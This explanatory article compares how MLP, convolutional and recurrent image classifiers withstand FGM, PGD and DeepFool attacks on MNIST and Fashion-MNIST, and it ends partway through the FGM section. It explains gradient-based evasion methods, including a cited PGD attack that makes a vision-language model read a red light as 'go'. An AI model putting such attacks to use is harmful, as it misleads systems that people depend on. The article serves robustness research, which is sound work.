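# Comparing the adversarial robustness of MLP, CNN and recurrent image classifiers under FGM, DeepFool and PGD attacks

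## The images, the three kinds of network and the attacker

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps returning the right label when somebody alters the picture to make it fail. A neural network that recognises 98 handwritten digits in 100 may get all of them wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect on it.

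Quite different networks share this weakness, but some kinds may hold up better than others. Three kinds can all classify small greyscale images well: the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which receives the image as one flat list of pixels; the convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over it; and the recurrent network, which processes it row by row. Comparing them requires testing them on the same images, under the same rule for what the attacker may do, with attacks good enough to find the failures that exist.

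### Two sets of small grey pictures

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998. The ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel is a grey level from 0 to 255. Experimenters usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). By convention, experimenters train on 60,000 images and test on the other 10,000.

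Fashion-MNIST uses exactly this format, with clothes instead of digits. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) describe building it at the online retailer Zalando from front-view photographs of 70,000 products. They shrank each photograph until its longest edge measured 28 pixels, sharpened and centred it, inverted the brightness and converted it to greyscale. The classes are T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots, with 7,000 images each. They left out white products because these had too little contrast with the background.

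Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify than MNIST. In the same paper, an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units correctly labels about 97% of the MNIST test images and 87.1% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so a person can still read a digit after fairly large changes to its greys. Fashion-MNIST has real shades and textures, so an attack that makes the same changes may well wipe out detail that matters.

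Neither set is a serious test of vision any more. Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, a blog post separate from the paper, called MNIST too easy, overused and unrepresentative of modern vision tasks; a single pixel is enough to tell most pairs of digits apart fairly well. Researchers still use both sets because they are small and every machine-learning library includes helpers for loading MNIST. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), for instance, tests a quantum learning architecture on them. Robustness researchers have a better reason than convenience, because on networks this small a computer can sometimes prove exactly how many test images an attacker could cause the network to misclassify. Such proofs soon require too much computation as networks grow.

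### From pixels to ten scores

All three kinds of network output ten numbers, called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

An MLP strings the rows of the image end to end into a list $x$ of 784 numbers. With one hidden layer, its logits are

$$z = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ forms a weighted sum of all the pixels for each hidden unit. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied to each sum (a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ combines the results into ten scores. Training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. The formula doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, so an MLP does just as well if the 784 pixels are shuffled the same way in every image before training.

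A CNN keeps the grid. Its basic part is a filter, a small square of weights $K_k$, which it applies at every position $(i,j)$ to produce a map $a_k$. For 3 by 3 filters and a single convolutional layer:

$$a_k(i,j) = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} K_k(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)\Big), \qquad z = W\,\mathrm{pool}(a) + c .$$

A filter applies the same nine weights at every position, so one that responds to a horizontal edge responds to it anywhere in the image. Pooling then shrinks each filter's output map, usually by keeping the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. Most CNNs repeat these steps before the last layer. The CNN that Durgule (2026) trained on Fashion-MNIST in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* applies them twice, and a fully connected layer then turns the remaining 3,136 numbers into ten.

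A recurrent network treats the image as a sequence of 28 rows, each a vector $x_t$ of 28 pixels, and carries a hidden state $h_t$ from one row to the next:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b), \quad t = 1,\dots,28, \qquad z = V h_{28} + c .$$

*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) gives this update rule for the plain recurrent network and includes MNIST digits among its test cases. The state is a running summary of the rows read so far. Information from the top row must persist through 27 more updates to affect the scores, while the bottom row enters at the last update. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with gates, learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state passes through each step. The gates make it easier for early rows to influence the scores.

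### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on one image, usually the cross-entropy loss. This loss turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and then takes $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

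During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the optimiser moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the same thing for the pixels. The result is the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Its sign says whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the loss or lower it, and its size says by how much. By the chain rule,

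$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The first factor has the same form in every network, but the second differs between the three families. In an MLP, the second factor is the product of the two weight matrices, with the slope of $\sigma$ at each hidden unit in between. In a CNN, a pixel affects the output through every filter position that covers it. In a recurrent network, the derivative for row $t$ passes back through all the later updates, which multiplies many matrices together and can make the derivative very small.

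*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy dated 2017) gives the derivative for a two-class MLP with sigmoid units. Each hidden unit with output $\delta$ contributes a factor $\delta(1-\delta)$, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. A gradient of zero gives the attacker no direction to move in.

### What the attacker knows and may change

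An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient above. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer, such as labelling a 3 as a 7.

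Few real attackers know that much. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says white-box attacks are still worth studying mainly because they test a system against the worst adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) adds that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

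The attacker also needs a limit, because someone who can repaint the whole image can turn a 3 into a real 7. The usual limit is a budget, $\varepsilon$, on the size of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the image. Three measures of size, called norms, are in common use. The table gives the sizes of two perturbations under each norm.

| Norm | Formula | 0.1 added to all 784 pixels | One pixel from black to white |
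|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ | 1 |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | $0.1 \times 784 = 78.4$ | 1 |

In L-infinity, flipping the single pixel is a change ten times as large as faintly greying the whole image, but in L1 it is 78 times smaller. A budget therefore means nothing without a norm. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ allows a strong attack in L-infinity but only a weak one in L1.

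Attackers with the corresponding budgets in the third column are not equally strong. Every perturbation that fits an L-infinity budget of 0.1 also fits an L2 budget of 2.8, but the L2 budget allows many others, such as flipping seven pixels completely and leaving the rest alone. An L1 budget of 78.4 allows all of these perturbations and also allows flipping 78 pixels. A network's true worst case at L2 2.8 is therefore at least as bad as at L-infinity 0.1.

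Units also cause confusion, especially in older papers. Biggio and colleagues cap the total change at 5,000 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is an L1 limit of 19.6, a quarter of the figure in the table. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.058, and multiplying by 28 gives an L2 norm of about 1.6. Under any norm, the altered pixels normally have to stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

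### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it would label correctly whatever the attacker did within the budget. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

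where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum runs over every allowed perturbation, so one bad $\delta$ is enough to lose an image.

Nobody can try every $\delta$, and random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Attacks search with the gradient instead, which works far better but isn't guaranteed to succeed. A perturbation that fools the network proves that it is not robust on that image, but if the attack finds none, the network may still be vulnerable. So if a model still labels 4,000 of 10,000 images correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 40% and could be zero. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,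 concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging example. Papers that count errors give the equivalent lower bound, and Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes the error rate that attacks produce as a lower bound on the true error rate.

This danger has misled comparisons between kinds of model from the start. Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. With five to ten added keywords, plain gradient descent evaded a linear classifier almost every time, while neural networks seemed much more robust. For many files, the flat gradient described above had kept the search from starting. Adding a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones let the attack evade the same networks far more often. Several years later, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*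 (2019) again found models that looked robust under established attacks but were quite fragile under another.

Sometimes the bound is tight. Durgule's CNN, after ordinary training, labelled 91.61% of the clean Fashion-MNIST test images correctly and none of the 10,000 under a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero, so that result is exact. A second copy, which Durgule trained on attacked images, kept 72.98% under the same attack, and here the true figure may be lower. (Durgule calls both numbers robust accuracy, as much of the literature does. Strictly, they are accuracies under one attack.)

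The other way to be exact is to prove that no perturbation works. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) does this for an MNIST classifier at L-infinity 0.1, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certifying that none exists for the rest. However, a certificate may apply to idealised arithmetic and not to the machine that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a small MNIST network sabotaged so that its accuracy was 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another, and reports that leading verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks can behave once deployed. Because the sabotage was deliberate, this result is a weak reason to distrust proofs about ordinary networks.

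Most comparisons rely on attacks, and three are common. The fast gradient method (FGM) computes the input gradient once and takes a single step along it, as large as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, treating the network as roughly linear near the image and using no budget. This gives a distance for each image, and the share of images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ is an accuracy that can be compared with those under FGM and PGD.

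### How researchers found the problem

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work in 2004 on spam filters, which a spammer could defeat with a few well-chosen words, and objects to dating it from 2014. In 2013 two groups independently used gradient methods to attack more capable models. One group, Biggio and colleagues, altered an image of a 3 until a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s labelled it a 7.

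Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in December 2013 and showed that deep networhad them. One of their MNIST networks, an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial distortion averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Networks with other architectures or other training data also misclassified some of the altered images. The paper has no MNIST results for convolutional networks, but the team suspected from its first experiments on larger photographs that these networks would behave similarly.

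The team pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would almost never hit. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler account. If every pixel in a weighted sum of $n$ pixels moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change is $78.4\,m$, which is large even though each pixel changes only slightly. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like such sums, and they named ReLU networks and LSTMs among the designs that are nearly linear on purpose. On that view, all three families should be fragile and differ only in degree. Deka and colleagues still listed the two accounts as conflicting in 2020, and theoretical work continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial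 Perturbations* (2026) addresses the subject for CNNs.

### How far results on these images carry

A comparison on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST can show how three designs behave when everything else is the same, and it takes little enough compute to repeat many times. It is also a good way to learn how robustness tests go wrong. However, it provides very little evidence about which modern vision system is safer.

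One reason is that many systems now combine a vision encoder with a language model, and both are transformers, which belong to none of the three families. These systems answer in free text instead of choosing from ten labels. The attacks still work on them. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a PGD attack on a photograph of a red traffic light makes the open model PaliGemma 2 answer "go" instead of "stop" within 20 steps. A ranking of MLPs, CNNs and LSTMs on 28-pixel digits is no help in predicting how hard that would be.

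The attacker is also unrealistic. NVIDIA notes that real attackers seldom control every pixel and may not care whether people notice the change. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images, which changes them too much to fit within a small L2 budget.

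Carlini and colleagues still defend the norm-bounded test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, although passing it does not make a model robust to them. Networks with only ordinary training on these two image sets tend to fail the test badly, as Durgule's did at a budget of 0.1, so comparing them mostly shows how quickly each one's accuracy falls as the budget grows.

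## Preparing classifiers that can be compared fairly

Suppose an MLP labels 30% of the attacked images correctly and a CNN labels 45%. The convolutional filters may explain the gap, but so may any other difference between the networks, such as size, accuracy on clean images, activation functions, training length, regularisation, pixel scaling or random initial weights. A fair comparison has to hold these factors equal or show how much they matter. It is usually hard to match both size and clean accuracy, because networks of different types but equal size tend to differ in clean accuracy.

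### Counting parameters

Size normally means the number of parameters (weights and offsets). A fully connected layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units has $nm + m$ of them. An MLP with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and ten outputs therefore has

$$(784\cdot128+128)+(128\cdot64+64)+(64\cdot10+10)=109{,}386 .$$

The first layer alone accounts for 92% of this total.

A plain recurrent network with 256 units needs one matrix for the 28 pixels of a row, one for the hidden state, a vector of offsets and an output layer:

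$$28\cdot256+256\cdot256+256+(256\cdot10+10)=75{,}530 .$$

PyTorch stores two offset vectors where this formula has one, so its parameter count is 75,786. An LSTM with the same 256 units has four sets of recurrent weights instead of one, giving it 294,410 parameters, nearly four times as many as the plain recurrent network.

For the CNN, take a common modern version of LeNet, LeCun's early network for reading digits. It has six 5 by 5 filters, then pooling, then sixteen 5 by 5 filters that each span all six maps, then pooling again. That leaves 400 numbers, which pass through fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10 units. With padding around the image in the first layer only, the count is

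$$156+2{,}416+48{,}120+10{,}164+850=61{,}706 .$$

Only 4% of these parameters belong to filters. By weight count, this CNN is mostly an MLP with a small convolutional front end.

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Change that matches the MLP's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 784-128-64-10 | 109,386 | 0.11 million | none |
| Plain recurrent, 256 units | 75,530 | 2.0 million | 312 units (109,522) |
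| LSTM, 256 units | 294,410 | 8.1 million | 150 units (108,910) |
| LeNet-style CNN | 61,706 | 0.42 million | first dense layer of 218 units (109,236) |

The last column shows that equal parameter counts are easy to get, but they are harder to interpret. The recurrent network applies the same weights 28 times, so it does almost 19 times as much arithmetic as the MLP despite having fewer parameters. The CNN in the last row reaches the target by enlarging its fully connected part, but adding filters instead would have produced a different network of the same size.

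### Equal accuracy or equal size

Matching clean accuracy makes the comparison fairer because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A network that starts at 87% can therefore lose fewer percentage points than one that starts at 92%. Matching size also helps because capacity itself can affect robustness. *RobArch* (2023), a study of CNN designs on larger photographs, found that more parameters generally meant more robustness when all the networks had trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Size wasn't the only factor, since its smallest design beat the standard ResNet-50, which has similar capacity, by 9.45 percentage points under a PGD attack.

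Classifiers can rarely be matched in both size and accuracy. A CNN usually classifies images of clothes more accurately than an MLP of the same size. The obvious ways to lower the CNN's accuracy are to shrink it, which undoes the match in size, or to stop its training early, which introduces a new difference.

Studies comparing CNNs and transformers disagree about how to make the comparison fair. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) attributed the reported lead of transformers to unequal training data, model sizes and training strategies. Under a unified set-up, the lead against adversarial attacks disappeared, and CNNs trained with the transformers' recipe did about as well. *RobustART* (2021) also aligned its training settings, yet found transformers more robust than CNNs to adversarial noise. Using the same settings therefore doesn't settle the comparison, because researchers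 still have to choose which settings to use. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objects to aligning settings at all. An earlier analysis had cut a transformer's training from 300 epochs (passes through the training images) to 100 and removed some of its regularisation to make it comparable with a CNN, which made the transformer underperform significantly. The 2022 paper instead trains each family by its own standard recipe, and argues that practitioners pick the best model that fits their memory and computing limits, whatever its parameter count.

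I think the two sides are answering different questions. A common recipe better isolates the effect of the design, while the best recipe for each family is better for choosing a network to use. On 28-pixel images, training takes little enough compute to do both. One set of networks can have equal sizes, with their clean accuracies reported, and a second set can have nearly equal clean accuracies, with their sizes reported.

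Another option is to correct for clean accuracy afterwards. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, did this for three networks: a LeNet, the much larger CNN ResNet50, and an MLP with a single hidden layer. They gave the MLP 7,500 hidden units so that its parameter count, about 23 million, would be of the same order as ResNet50's. They then attacked each network with FGSM, the L-infinity form of FGM, at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3, and computed

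$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon ,$$

where $f(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$. A network that loses nothing scores 1.

Dividing by $f(0)$ corrects for differences in clean accuracy, but it can also make a bad classifier look robust. If one network's accuracy falls from 98% to 49% and another's falls from 80% to 44%, the second keeps a larger share of its accuracy (55% against 50%) but still gets more attacked images wrong. A network that labels every image "3" has 10% accuracy at every budget, so $R=1$. Relative scores are therefore useful only when reported with the raw accuracies.

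### Activation functions

MLPs and CNNs mostly use ReLU activations, while plain recurrent networks normally use tanh and the gates of an LSTM use the logistic function. A difference in robustness between a ReLU network and a tanh network could therefore come from either the architecture or the activation function. An easy control is to train an MLP and a CNN with tanh as well.

This control matters because the activation function alone can change the results a great deal. Bečková, Pócoš and Farkaš (2020), in *Computational Analysis of Robustness in Neural Network Classifiers*, gave their hidden units the logistic function

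$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

and varied the temperature $T$. The slope at zero is $1/(4T)$, so $T=1/64$ gives something close to a step (slope 16) and $T=16$ an almost flat curve (slope 1/64). They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at eleven temperatures. On two sets of small colour images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), they trained a CNN at seven temperatures. The best clean accuracies were about 98%, 90%, 92% and 65%. After every epoch they attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, and on all four datasets the steeper functions gave more robust-looking networks.

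Much of that robustness may not be real. *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (Bečková, 2024), a doctoral thesis that returns to the experiment, attributes it to steep units saturating and leaving the attacker with useless gradients. A second attack relied less on gradients, altering up to three pixels and trying black and white for each by brute force. In support of the thesis's explanation, the temperature no longer seemed to matter for the CNNs under this attack, though the steep MLPs still did best. Whether or not the robustness is real, it complicates a comparison between families, because the measured accuracy changed with the activation function while the architecture stayed the same.

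The 2020 paper also concludes that a simple MLP is much more robust than a CNN. Its design can't support that conclusion, because it used only grey images for the MLPs and only colour images for the CNNs. The difference in robustness could come entirely from the datasets.

More recent functions show the same sensitivity. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, put eleven of them into one modified ResNet-18, a CNN, and trained each version adversarially on CIFAR-10. They tested with FGSM at 8/255, about 0.031, and added random noise to the test images. Some of their accuracies under attack, in per cent:

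| Activation function | Fixed learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96 | 50.67 |
| RReLU | 67.00 | 57.60 |
| HardTanh | 58.54 | 47.55 |
| TELU | 52.40 | 53.74 |
| Softplus | 49.72 | 58.86 |
| CELU | 42.02 | 57.64 |
| GELU | 38.25 | 37.54 |

With a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps), ReLU ranked first of the eleven activation functions. When the rate fell during training, Softplus ranked first and ReLU fifth. The strength of the attack used in training also affected the scores. In shorter runs of 100 epochs, the SELU version scored 29.89% after training against 7-step PGD and 60.05% after training against 21-step PGD.

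Dang and colleagues report one number per setting and no spread, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. Their tables appear to list the same ReLU network with the falling learning rate twice, once at 55.95% and once at 50.67%. If these are two runs of one configuration, TELU's 3.07-point lead over ReLU in that column means very little.

### Training length, regularisation and the optimiser

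Matching the number of epochs looks fair, but families learn at different speeds, and robustness keeps changing after clean accuracy has levelled off. Kunhardt and colleagues measured $R$ at six points during training, averaged over 20 copies of each network:

| Network and dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 50 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.272 | 0.294 | 0.313 (epoch 300) |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.438 | 0.544 | 0.521 (epoch 300) |
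| ResNet50, MNIST | 0.243 | 0.405 | 0.572 (epoch 125) |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.034 (epoch 300) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.156 | 0.063 | 0.097 (epoch 300) |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.139 (epoch 125) |

On MNIST, LeNet was clearly more robust than ResNet50 at epoch 50, but the ranking had reversed by the end of training. The MLP's score rose with training on digits and fell with training on photographs, so longer training does not consistently help or hurt. The high first-epoch scores on CIFAR-10 are probably due partly to dividing by a low clean accuracy. The learning rate also dropped tenfold halfway through training, so the later changes may not be due to the extra epochs alone. These results cover only FGSM.

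The dataset made a larger difference than any other factor in that table. Preprocessing may explain part of this, because the team enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels so that identical networks could take both datasets. In preliminary tests, models trained on the enlarged digits were slightly less robust than those trained on the originals, although the networks also differed. Comparing an MLP on ordinary MNIST with a CNN on enlarged MNIST would therefore confound the effect of architecture with that of preprocessing.

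Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, is another setting that people rarely report with care. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that a network with a weight decay of 0.000004 had 87% accuracy on clean images and 41% under transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a different network. With a weight decay of 0.0002, clean accuracy was 94%, but accuracy under transfer attacks was 0%. The same increase raised accuracy from 26% to 32% under attacks that only query the model for its answers. Neither type of attack is white-box, so the figures may not carry over to FGM or PGD, but they show that a setting that improves robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another.

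Weight decay may also interact with training length. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies robustness that appears only late in training, and cites earlier work in which weight decay delayed the internal changes that accompany it. It sets weight decay to 0.01 for its MLPs and to zero for its other networks. Comparing MLPs with the other networks under these settings would confound the effect of architecture with the effect of the delay.

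The hyperparameter tests in Podder and Ghosh (2024), *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, are mostly useful as a warning. They varied one setting at a time and attacked with FGSM at 0.1 on MNIST:

- Going from 100 to 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy under attack from 9% to 13%.
- Going from almost no dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to a rate of 0.5 raised it from 6% to 11%.
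- The Adadelta optimiser gave 10.5% and Adam 7.4%.

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy, so nearly all of these networks were failing to classify the images. The tables don't include accuracy on clean images, and five epochs of training may leave a network far less well trained with one optimiser than with another.

More seriously, Podder and Ghosh's "CNN" for MNIST flattens the image and passes it through dense layers, so it is an MLP. The results for different numbers of hidden units are identical to those for different numbers of classes. One reported accuracy is 1.24, which is impossible. Podder and Ghosh also credit new hyperparameters with raising Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 19% to 59.7%, but the new settings cut the attack budget from their standard 0.1 to 0.01, which could explain the whole gain.

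### Attack the pixels, not the normalised values

Many training scripts normalise images by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $s$ before passing them to the network. For MNIST the usual values are $\mu = 0.1307$ and $s = 0.3081$. Normalising is harmless in training but causes two errors if the attack then works on the normalised values.

The first problem is that normalisation shrinks the attack budget. A change of 0.1 in normalised units is a change of only $0.1\times0.3081=0.031$ in pixel values, less than a third of the apparent size. If the script for one family normalises and the script for another doesn't, the normalised family will seem more robust for reasons unrelated to its design.

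The second error is clipping normalised images to the wrong range. Attack libraries clip images to between 0 and 1, by default or on request, but after normalisation black is $-0.42$ and white is 2.82. Clipping therefore turns black into a grey of 0.13 and white into a grey of 0.44 on the original pixel scale. This changes the white strokes by 0.56, far more than any usual attack budget allows, and the resulting loss of accuracy comes from the clipping rather than the attack.

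The remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. The attacker then faces

$$g(x)=f\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right), \qquad 0\le x\le 1,$$

and backpropagation carries the gradient through the division automatically. Reshaping belongs inside the model too: flattening for the MLP, cutting into rows for the recurrent network. The same attack code can then hand the same 28 by 28 array to every family, with the same budget and the same limits.

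### Sampling error, seeds and repeated attacks

Even with identical settings, two measured accuracies will differ somewhat by chance. One source of chance is the choice of test images. If a network's true accuracy under an attack is $p$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 53%. Many studies test on subsets of this size because iterative attacks are slow.

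Two networks should be tested on the same images, since images that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out of the difference in accuracy. Suppose one network is 2 percentage points more accurate on 1,000 images. If it alone is right on 60 images and the other alone is right on 40, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point. If the split is 260 to 240, the standard error is 2.2 points.

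The random seed is the second source of chance, and none of the above accounts for it. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, so different seeds give different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small CNNs on MNIST that differed only in their seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They used a verifier to look for proofs of robustness on the first 100 test images. At an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for test accuracy.

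So networks with almost the same clean accuracy can still differ greatly in measured robustness. The small test set doesn't explain these differences. All ten networks were tested on the same images, and their scores on the first 50 and the last 50 had a correlation of 0.986, so the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other.

I would still be careful about applying the 28.9 to attacks. A proof that doesn't finish within the five-minute limit can't count as a success, so part of the spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is. Le and Cao also normalised their data, and it is unclear whether 0.007 refers to pixels or to normalised values.

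The spread under attack can be much smaller, and it depends on the architecture. The 20 copies that Kunhardt and colleagues trained on MNIST had standard deviations in $R$ at the end of training of 0.001 for the MLP, 0.011 for LeNet and 0.040 for ResNet50. An experimenter who sees almost no variation among several MLPs and then trains a single CNN will be far too confident in the comparison, so each family needs to be trained with several seeds. With five seeds per family and a standard deviation of 5 points in each, the difference between two families' averages has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a lead of 4 points would not be convincing.

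Repeating an attack on one trained network doesn't show how the result would change with another training seed. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, so its result varies a little from run to run, but that variation only shows how dependable the attack is. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) illustrates why, using networks with the same architecture and training but different initial weights. The same attack found adversarial examples in quite different places around the same image, even though the networks were about equally accurate and equally hard to attack overall. FGM and the usual form of DeepFool have no random start, so ten repeats on a network without random layers give the same accuracy each time and a standard deviation of zero.

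A table that includes "± 0.2" therefore needs a note explaining what varied. If only the attack's starting point varied, the figure can't be used to judge whether MLPs differ from CNNs. Attacking five networks from one family ten times each still provides only five observations of that family.

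## The fast gradient method: one step, three norms

The fast gradient method (FGM) approximates the network's loss as a linear function of the input and takes the single step of a given size that most increases this approximation. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The best step depends on the norm used to measure its size, so each norm gives a different version of the attack.

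### The best step on a straight slope

Write $g=\nabla_x L$ for the input gradient. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta ,\qquad g\cdot\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the largest $g\cdot\delta$ that the budget allows. Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on it:

$$g\cdot\delta\;\le\;\|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q ,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

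$\|g\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L-infinity and L1 are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) uses the same argument to prove that some perturbation always reaches the upper bound. The predicted rise in the loss, or gain, is therefore the budget times the dual norm of the gradient.

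| Norm of the budget | Best step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ |
| L2 | $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$ | $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ |
| L1 | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$ on the pixel $k$ with the largest $\lvert g_k\rvert$, zero elsewhere | $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$ |

Under the L-infinity norm, each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, so the attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under the L1 norm, all pixels share a total budget of $\varepsilon$, so the attack puts it all on the pixel with the steepest gradient. If several pixels tie for steepest, the attacker can split the budget among them in any way.

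*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) listed all three steps less than a year after Goodfellow and colleagues published the first. Its printed L1 formula omits the sign, so code that follows it exactly will sometimes change the chosen pixel in the wrong direction.

For an image of three pixels with gradient $(3,-4,0)$ and a budget of 1, the L-infinity step is $(1,-1,0)$, with a gain of $3+4=7$. The L2 step is $(0.6,-0.8,0)$, with a gain of $1.8+3.2=5$, and the L1 step is $(0,-1,0)$, with a gain of 4. None of the steps changes the third pixel, because its gradient is zero.

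These gains don't show that the network is weakest in L-infinity, since a budget of 1 allows much more there than in L1. A fairer comparison rescales each step to size 1 under each norm in turn:

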